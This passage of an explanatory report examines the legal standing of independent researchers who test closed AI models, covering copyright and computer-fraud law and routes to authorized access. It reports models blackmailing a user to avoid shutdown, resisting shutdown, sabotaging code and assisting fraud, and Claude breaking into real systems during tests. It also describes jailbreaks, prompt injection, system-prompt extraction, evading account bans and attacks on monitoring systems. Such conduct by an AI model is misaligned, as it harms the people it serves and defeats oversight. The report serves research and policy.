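A rate limit restricts how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Researchers who repeat one scenario hundreds of times run into these limits quickly. Perlmutter doubted that a rate limit controls access to a work in the legal sense, because the user only has to wait and doesn't have to supply anything.

The supporters had said that researchers get around rate limits with programs that pause for longer each time they receive an error. Perlmutter pointed out that this keeps the researcher within the limit, and that OpenAI taught customers how to do it in its own documentation. The supporters also mentioned sending requests from changing network addresses, which looks more like evasion. On that method, she relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com*, a 2016 decision by a federal court in Indiana. A website had blocked traffic from certain internet providers, and the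 court found that the block did not effectively control access because people could still reach the site through other providers.

Her reasoning on network addresses is weaker than her reasoning on pauses. She called the record on the point thin and cited only one trial court. A company could also argue that a per-customer limit differs from a block on one provider, because a customer who has used up an allowance has no other permitted way to get more.

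### Safeguards on outputs

The dispute over safeguards matters most to people who test how models behave. Perlmutter divided the safeguards into three kinds:

- separate programs that check prompts before they reach the model, or check answers before they reach the user
- hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, often called a system prompt
- training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text

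She concluded that none of them effectively controls access to a work. A password system blocks access until the user supplies the right information, but a safeguard lets nearly all requests through, so an ordinary user needs no special information to gain access. Safeguards are also unreliable. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to get past them.

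Even if the safeguards did count as access controls, Perlmutter doubted that researchers were circumventing them. The record contained no evidence that the system processed a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. She reasoned that a jailbreak prompt might defeat a safeguard's purpose without disabling or avoiding the technology itself. She thought adding strings of seemingly random text to a prompt came closest to traditional circumvention, but did not think it clearly qualified.

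The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. A study they cited found that this can happen by accident when a customer trains a model on harmless examples. Perlmutter reasoned that it is hard to argue safety training is an effective lock if a customer can remove it without noticing.

This part of the analysis is persuasive for a general safety filter but could be weaker for a narrow one. Suppose a company added a filter solely to stop its model from reproducing a particular novel. The filter would let almost every prompt through, as Perlmutter observed of safety filters, but it would restrict access to a specific copyrighted work. Courts have applied Section 1201 to weak controls.

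### The missing evidence of harm

The supporters also had to prove that Section 1201 itself was holding back research. Their best example was the study *MasterKey*, which tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots. It left Baidu's Ernie out of the main experiment partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. Perlmutter accepted that the suspensions had limited the study, but *MasterKey* did not say that fear of the law had kept the researchers from getting around them. It also did not report any trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

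The supporters' other example was Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly banned. Southen finished the project after opening two more accounts. Midjourney banned those too, but Perlmutter found no sign that it had threatened a Section 1201 claim over them. She also observed that Southen and his co-authors gave no support for their statement that the suspensions cost hundreds of dollars.

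The remaining claim was that Section 1201 deterred AI researchers in general. Longpre and colleagues had cited the petition before the Office as a sign of this, but Perlmutter replied that asking for an exemption can't prove that anyone needs it. They had also noted that OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, had accused the newspaper of hacking. Perlmutter did not think the accusation was clearly linked to Section 1201. It could still worry a researcher, because OpenAI's court filing described unwelcome testing of its model as hacking.

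Her demand for examples was strict, because researchers who drop a project rarely document why. She wanted at least one concrete project that somebody had abandoned because of Section 1201, though she did not insist on threatening letters or lawsuits. Hundreds of pages of comments and studies contained no such example. Other harms in the record had nothing to do with Section 1201, and no copyright exemption could have stopped them. Companies changed their models without notice, did not always disclose which model a customer was using, and withdrew data that had once come with the answers.

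Another of Perlmutter's reasons for refusing was that an exemption might imply that the same testing was illegal for anyone it didn't cover, when it was probably legal for everybody. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, and the final rule took effect on October 28, 2024, according to IPWatchdog.

### NTIA's disagreement over hidden instructions

The Commerce Department's NTIA, which advises the Register on exemptions, supported the petition. It agreed with Perlmutter that new accounts and rate limits were outside Section 1201. But it thought a researcher who used a jailbreak prompt to get a model's system prompt would be circumventing an access control, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal that text.

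NTIA's example, the system prompt, is a difficult one for Perlmutter's side. A system prompt is a fixed piece of writing that exists before the user asks for it, so it is easier to describe as a copyrighted work than a model's answer is, and the company withholds it from everyone. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompts, as the record described them, were unlikely to be circumvention. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer has instructed its model to hide something would therefore be relying on one agency's view against another's.

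NTIA also thought Section 1201 could still deter a researcher who had already broken a company's terms, because its penalties may be heavier than those for breach of contract. As a fallback, it asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research, arguing that biased or infringing output could itself be a "security flaw". She declined. Nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption, the evidence might not have been enough, and the exemption's conditions on ownership or permission would still have excluded most tests of closed models.

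Perlmutter was also concerned that NTIA's version, which would have dropped those conditions, would exempt uninvited testing on a company's servers. Because large models cost money to run, such testing might raise the company's costs and affect its ability to offer free or cheap services. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, attributed the disagreement to the agencies' different roles, saying that NTIA tends to look at policy while the Office looks at what Section 1201 authorizes it to do.

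### Reassurance without protection

Some supporters treated the refusal as a partial win. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy told AI testers in a post that they had "cause to celebrate", because researchers threatened under Section 1201 could now cite the government's own reasoning in reply. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the post, had argued the case on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, so the Center had an interest in presenting the result as a success. Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, agreed that the decision reduced the risk but thought it still sometimes left researchers in a legal gray area.

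Both accounts make the decision sound firmer than it was. Cohen wrote that it "clearly states" that several common methods do not violate Section 1201, but Perlmutter wrote only that they were unlikely to on the evidence before her, parts of which she called thin. Both accounts also count prompt injection among the cleared methods. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Perlmutter observed that the research in the record focused on jailbreak prompts. Her reasoning probably extends to a researcher who plants instructions in their own test documents, but it applies less clearly to one who plants them where another company's system will read them.

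The recommendation explains why an agency refused an exemption. It does not bind courts, though a judge could find it persuasive. Without an exemption, an auditor would have to argue in court, at their own expense, about what "effectively controls access" means, rather than point to a regulation and show that they met its conditions.

Some research could still be illegal even if Perlmutter's analysis is entirely correct. The Center warns that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose. For example, a researcher who decrypts a model stored on a phone to look for a security flaw may qualify for the security exemption, but may not if the purpose is to find out whether the model flatters or deceives its users.

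### AI research in the current rulemaking

Perlmutter had invited researchers to return in the next round with better evidence. In April 2026, GitHub gave developers an overview of the coming round and mentioned the failed petition, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

The notice of October 28, 2026 sorted 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested medical repair exemption, into ten classes. Gayed lists captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair among them, none of which involves testing AI models. In renewing the exemptions for text and data mining, the Office confirmed in the notice that academic researchers at nonprofit institutions may bypass locks to compile training data for AI models, within those exemptions' limits. This doesn't help people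 who audit someone else's model.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026. Anyone who missed the deadline will normally have to wait for the round after this one, whose exemptions would begin in late 2030. Supporters of an AI exemption would then still have to find a project that Section 1201 itself had stopped, since no such example was available in 2024.

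### Adversarial prompts under the CFAA

Section 1201 covers bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work, while the CFAA covers using a computer without permission, so the same act can be lawful under one and a crime under the other. Nosal's CFAA conviction involved the use of a current employee's valid password, which would not usually count as circumvention under the decisions that Perlmutter followed. Her conclusion about accounts therefore does not settle whether the CFAA allows a banned user to come back.

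None of the leading CFAA cases involved prompts to an AI model, so they apply only by analogy. An ordinary customer has permission to send the model text and receive its answers. Terms that forbid certain tests limit what the customer may use that access for, and after *Van Buren*, misusing access does not by itself exceed it. Kerr and Judge Bates would both look for an authentication check, and a model's safeguard does not perform one, because it responds to the content of a prompt without verifying who sent it.

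A developer could answer that a safeguard is a technical barrier, not just a contract term, so using an adversarial prompt to get a blocked answer is like opening a folder the user has no access to. The comparison is strained for most outputs, because the CFAA's definition concerns information in the computer that the person is not entitled to obtain. An answer generated on request was not stored anywhere beforehand, so a tester who gets a model to lie can hardly be described as taking something from the developer's files.

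The developer's argument improves when the information already exists:

- **The system prompt** is stored text that the company keeps from all its customers. A court would have to decide whether training a model to withhold it closes a gate.
- **Personal details that a model memorized in training** are harder to classify. The model does not hold them in a file, but it may reproduce them word for word.
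- **Another customer's conversations** belong behind that customer's login. Someone who used a prompt to reach them would be in a similar position to someone who changed a number in a web address and saw a stranger's record.
- **A company's live systems** may be within reach of an AI agent. If a tester talks a shop's customer service agent into revealing other people's orders, the tester has used the agent to get information that their own account did not allow.

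Most misalignment tests can avoid these problems. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would leak a secret can invent one and put it in a file on their own computer, so that the test doesn't expose anyone's real confidential information.

A developer might also rely on the CFAA's separate ban on damaging a computer. Unlike the Boston students' talk, a prompt is a transmission to a computer, so the claim would depend on whether the prompt causes damage. A prompt that produces a disturbing answer in the tester's own conversation doesn't change the model for anyone else. Flooding a service until it slows down could cause damage by impairing the service's availability, and feeding a model false material in the hope that the developer trains on it could do so by impairing the model's integrity.

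A lawsuit usually requires $5,000 in losses, and a company might count the hours its staff spent investigating suspicious traffic. Those hours could add up quickly if the company mistook the tests for an attack, but courts have disagreed since *Van Buren* about whether such costs count.

The Justice Department's charging policy protects many AI testers because it tells prosecutors not to charge people just for breaking a public web service's terms, whatever they were studying. The policy's instruction on good-faith research covers more conduct but applies only to security research, so the dispute between NTIA and Perlmutter over the meaning of "security flaw" arises here too. A model that deceives its operator could be a security problem if the operator relies on it to guard a network, but a model that tells customers comforting lies is harder to classify as one.

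The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported after the 2024 decision that the Justice Department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. The department had not changed its charging policy by May 2026.

### A banned auditor returns

Suppose an independent auditor wants to test whether a closed model lies about its own mistakes. The auditor opens an account and uses a program to run 400 conversations, each giving the model a chance to hide an error it has made. The company's monitoring system flags the account and closes it. The auditor opens another account and finishes the study. The table breaks this example into steps and adds one in which the auditor ignores a lawyer's letter.

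| Step | Section 1201 | CFAA | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an account and runs the scenarios | No circumvention | Low risk, because the account gives permission | Depends on whether the terms allow uninvited tests |
| Slows the program when it reaches a rate limit | No circumvention, in the Copyright Office's view | Low risk | Complies with the limit |
| Rewords prompts that the model refuses | Probably no circumvention | Probably lawful, but not settled | Likely breach if the terms prohibit bypassing safeguards |
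| Opens a new account after the ban | Probably no circumvention | Uncertain | Breach if the terms prohibit returning |
| Continues after a lawyer's letter withdraws permission | Same as before the letter | Serious risk | Breach, and the company may ask a court to stop the tests |

The first two steps would create little legal risk beyond the contract. At the third, the auditor is relying on Perlmutter's reading of Section 1201. If a court rejected that reading and treated a prompt in each of the 400 conversations as a separate act of circumvention, statutory damages would range from $80,000 (400 × $200) to $1 million (400 × $2,500). The recommendation would still help the auditor ask for a lower award, because a published government analysis is good evidence that the auditor had no reason to believe they were breaking the law.

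Opening the new account is the hardest step to judge under the CFAA. In the auditor's favor, the sign-up page is open to the public and the company's own system issued the new login. Bates did not think the researchers in *Sandvig* would bypass a gate by logging in to accounts that broke the sites' terms, but nobody had banned them. The company would compare the auditor to Power Ventures, which carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The decision in favor of hiQ would not help the auditor much, because it concerned pages that anyone could read without an account.

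Much would depend on what the company had told the auditor. If it had sent only an automated notice that the account had broken the rules, the auditor could argue that the company had closed one account, not banned the person. That argument would be weaker if the company had forbidden the auditor to use the service again, and weaker still if its lawyer had sent a letter. Federal prosecutors would also treat a clear letter as withdrawing permission. They might still decline to charge a good-faith researcher, but they would first have to accept that testing a model for lying is security research.

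An auditor who returns after the company revokes access can show good faith more easily with a new account in their real name, though the company can also find and close that account more easily. A false name would invite comparison with the fake accounts that led hiQ to lose its contract case, and could lead to an accusation of fraud. Borrowing a colleague's login could be worse under the CFAA, even if the colleague is still a customer in good standing, because the ruling against Nosal suggests that a colleague cannot restore access that the company has revoked.

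The auditor has the weakest defense against the contract claim, but probably also the least to lose from it. Anthropic's terms, for example, prohibit opening a new account to get around a ban, so an auditor who did this would breach them even if the study harmed nobody. Damages would probably be small, but a court could order the auditor to stay off the service, and an auditor who disobeyed would face court penalties. The auditor could still publish the results from the first account, since neither Section 1201 nor the CFAA prohibits reporting a model's outputs.

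## Who may test closed AI models, 2025 to 2026

An auditor who has the developer's permission avoids most of these legal questions. Outsiders can now get permission in four main ways: through a company's published safe harbor, its bounties and research programs, a contract to evaluate its models, or, in Europe, a code of practice that commits developers to admit outside evaluators. These routes differ in who may test and what they may test, and the developer often has a say in what testers publish. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

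### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne added a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to the Gold Standard it already offered for security research. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The new standard covers tests of a model's behavior, unintended outputs, robustness, and ways around its safety rules. It would cover a test of whether a model deceives its users, even if the deception didn't let anyone break into a computer.

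A company that adopts the standard makes four commitments, as HackerOne (2026) announced them:

- It recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized.
- It refrains from legal action.
- It grants "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service.
- It supports researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorized research.

The first commitment is the most valuable, because authorization also weakens a prosecutor's case. The exemption from terms of service is harder to rely on, because a researcher would need to know which terms the company has lifted, and the word "limited" suggests that some remain. The company does not say whether the support it promises includes paying for a lawyer.

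None of the four commitments keeps a researcher's account open, so the standard does not provide the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

The standard also applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds a customer service agent on a model rented from OpenAI. The bank can authorize tests of its agent, but it can't waive OpenAI's terms for the underlying model. HackerOne explains in its guidance that adopting the standard doesn't change the scope of a company's program. A developer whose program listed its website but not its models could display the safe harbor badge without inviting anyone to test the models.

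The Gold Standard is on by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Once they have, they can switch it off only through HackerOne.

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI has adopted the standard is unconfirmed. The January announcement named no AI developer that had. It listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but a customer can run a bounty program without adopting the standard. Anthropic's own bounty terms lack the authorization and the exemption from conflicting terms, two of the standard's four commitments. HackerOne offers the standard to its own customers, and OpenAI launched its bounty program with a competitor, Bugcrowd. Neither developer answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

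### Bounties and research programs

Developers' own programs usually admit people one at a time. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants, then commissions particular tests and chooses which members to invite. CyberScoop reported that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also takes applications for a separate program on safety and misuse. Network members have permission to run the tests OpenAI requests. A researcher with a different theory about how its models deceive people would have to interest OpenAI in it or use an ordinary account.

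Bounties can be even narrower. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions in a biological safety challenge. It chose the participants and required a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy is easy to justify when a successful entry could help someone make a weapon, but the same terms would be much harder to defend for a study of whether a model admits its mistakes.

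Confidentiality can also affect people who report a problem without joining a program. OpenAI asks anyone who submits an encrypted report of a security incident to share the information "unconditionally", which makes it hard to insist on a publication date. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company, which has set itself no deadline.

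A fellowship can give a researcher more freedom. An outside researcher on a fellowship run by Anthropic led the work for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents. An earlier report in the series described models, including Claude, blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic was willing to publish findings that reflected badly on its own products, but its staff co-wrote the paper, so the work was a collaboration with the developer rather than an independent check.

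Outsiders have also run a program without the developers. Palisade Research, which had tested whether models resist being shut down, held a Misalignment Bounty from August 5 to September 9, 2025, asking the public for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report that it received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. Unlike a developer, Palisade could publish whatever it found convincing, but it couldn't promise that a developer wouldn't take action against an entrant's account. The number of submissions suggests that many people will look for misalignment if invited. Only about 3% won awards, which suggests that an open program requires a lot of sorting.

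### What METR could judge

Developers give the deepest access to organizations they invite in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more of this access than most. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on similar work at OpenAI. METR says both projects found new weaknesses. A customer with an ordinary account could not have done this work, because the monitoring systems run inside the companies.

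METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that METR also ran between February 16 and March 16. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review private evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. Each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report (METR, 2026).

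A review published on October 20, 2026 shows what an outsider can learn even from limited access. Using only Anthropic's internal risk report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

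The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review can't examine the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's judgment of how much the examples matter.

The terms of that review let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. In an earlier review, from October 2025, METR (2025) assessed the redactions Anthropic had made to its own risk report and found them justified on balance. Such reviews are useful when the public can't see what was redacted, though a reviewer can vouch only for material it has seen.

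On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions but can still require METR to remove sensitive details.

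METR published two reports on November 5 that drew on much wider access than the October review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold the company had set for itself, and thought the models might already have crossed it. METR had private company data to support this view.

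This time Anthropic used its right to redact, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

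METR could therefore state its conclusions more freely in November than in October, but it could show readers less of the evidence behind them. The missing evidence matters because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached different conclusions from it.

### What European and state rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses retaliation directly. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The safety chapter covers the most advanced models, those that could pose risks across society. It generally requires an independent evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

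After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning text where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, so the tests should still be new to later models.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Suspending an account in response to a critical paper would almost certainly count as technical retaliation. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

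These are the strongest terms any route offers, but the developer still selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. The terms do not cover a student in Berlin who opens an ordinary account and tests a model without applying.

The American state laws impose duties on developers but do much less for outside researchers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Its whistleblower protections are for employees. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit requirement creates work for organizations that a developer hires, but it doesn't stop the developer from suing or suspending an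 uninvited researcher.

Governments can also have difficulty getting access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets them choose which ones.

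| Route | Who gets in | What they may test | Protection from lawsuits and suspension | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anyone acting in good faith | The adopting company's own AI systems, within its program's scope | No legal action; no promise about accounts | Depends on the company's program rules |
| OpenAI's network and 2025 biology bounty | People OpenAI selects | What OpenAI commissions or specifies | Depends on the agreement | OpenAI, where a nondisclosure agreement applies |
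| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Six METR staff | Internal systems and private data as well as models | Depends on the agreement | METR decides its conclusions; Anthropic may redact evidence |
| European code | Evaluators who meet the developer's criteria | Serious risks, including in versions with fewer safeguards | No legal or technical retaliation if they meet the conditions | Evaluators, after a delay of up to 30 business days in most cases |

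### Proposals for reporting and auditing

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, covers how to report and share flaws that outsiders find in AI systems. AI largely lacks the standard procedures that software security has for reporting a flaw and passing it to everyone affected. The paper proposes standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for the people who file them. It also recommends that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws under a legal safe harbor, and calls for a shared system to send each report to every company that may need it.

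Sharing reports matters because many flaws carry over from one model to another. If a researcher finds a prompt that leads one company's model to hide its mistakes, a competitor's model may respond the same way. The researcher might currently have to approach each developer separately and accept different terms each time. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbor aligns with.

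A standard report would help most with behavior that other people can reproduce. It would help less with questions about how a company trains or monitors its models, which outsiders can't answer by prompting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using private information, including a model's internal workings, training records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can cause harm inside it.

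The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best auditing available in January 2026 and wanted it to be the minimum for all frontier developers. They recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at that level see more private information and rely less on the company's word. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

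On that scale, METR's October review, which relied on Anthropic's own report, looks closer to the first level, while METR's work with employee-like access looks closer to the second.

Brundage and colleagues also want to protect auditors from pressure. They would standardize audit contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. A separate nonprofit would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The public might see only a redacted report, but the company's board would get the full version. Several coauthors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would probably gain work from such a system.

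### Open protection or vetted access

Both papers argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own models, but they differ on whom to protect. Longpre and colleagues want a safe harbor for anyone who follows the rules. Brundage and colleagues support "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors comply with established best practices.

The main argument for vetting evaluators is the risk of misuse. To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, evaluators often need a version without its usual safeguards, and mistakes with such a version can hurt people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation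 with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet.

The incidents are a good reason not to give everyone a model without safeguards, but a weaker reason to trust vetting, since the partner had already been approved. They also show a benefit of outside scrutiny. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and the company found it in August only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

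Evaluators that hold companies' secrets also become targets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codename at the most restricted levels (METR, 2026). It still had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Hundreds of small research groups with the same access would be harder to secure.

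Critics of vetting worry that a developer will choose people it is comfortable with. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison fails because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

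Access is a bigger problem for METR than money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donors can't arrange for it to work inside Anthropic. Developers have also given it access to models and usage credits for its evaluations and other research.

METR's published work counts against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticize it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. The October review was also blunt. Readers can't know whether an evaluator less dependent on the company's goodwill would have been blunter or asked for different evidence.

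Selection also affects which questions people ask. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre argued that fear of losing their accounts or their chances of a job at the company discourages testers without elite connections from tackling some problems. A safe harbor open to everyone would bring in more testers with more varied interests and make results easier to check. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anyone with an account can try to repeat a test that Palisade ran through a public service, whereas only METR and Anthropic can reassess the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

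The misuse argument is much stronger when testers seek abilities that the public doesn't have, such as those that come with model weights, removed safeguards or access to internal monitoring systems. A developer has good reason to check who is asking for these. But testing a public model for deception requires only the access that any paying customer already has. Protecting that research would not give criminals a new tool, though some would claim to be researchers when a company tried to ban them.

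A developer could reduce that problem by judging researchers on their conduct rather than their credentials, as the copyright exemption for security research does. It could ask them to register an account in their real name, describe the test beforehand and stay within a spending limit. A person would then review the account before the developer suspended it. An independent auditor could meet those conditions without joining a university or an accredited firm. The developer would have to pay for the reviews, and it would still need a faster process for tests involving weapons or live attacks on other people's systems.
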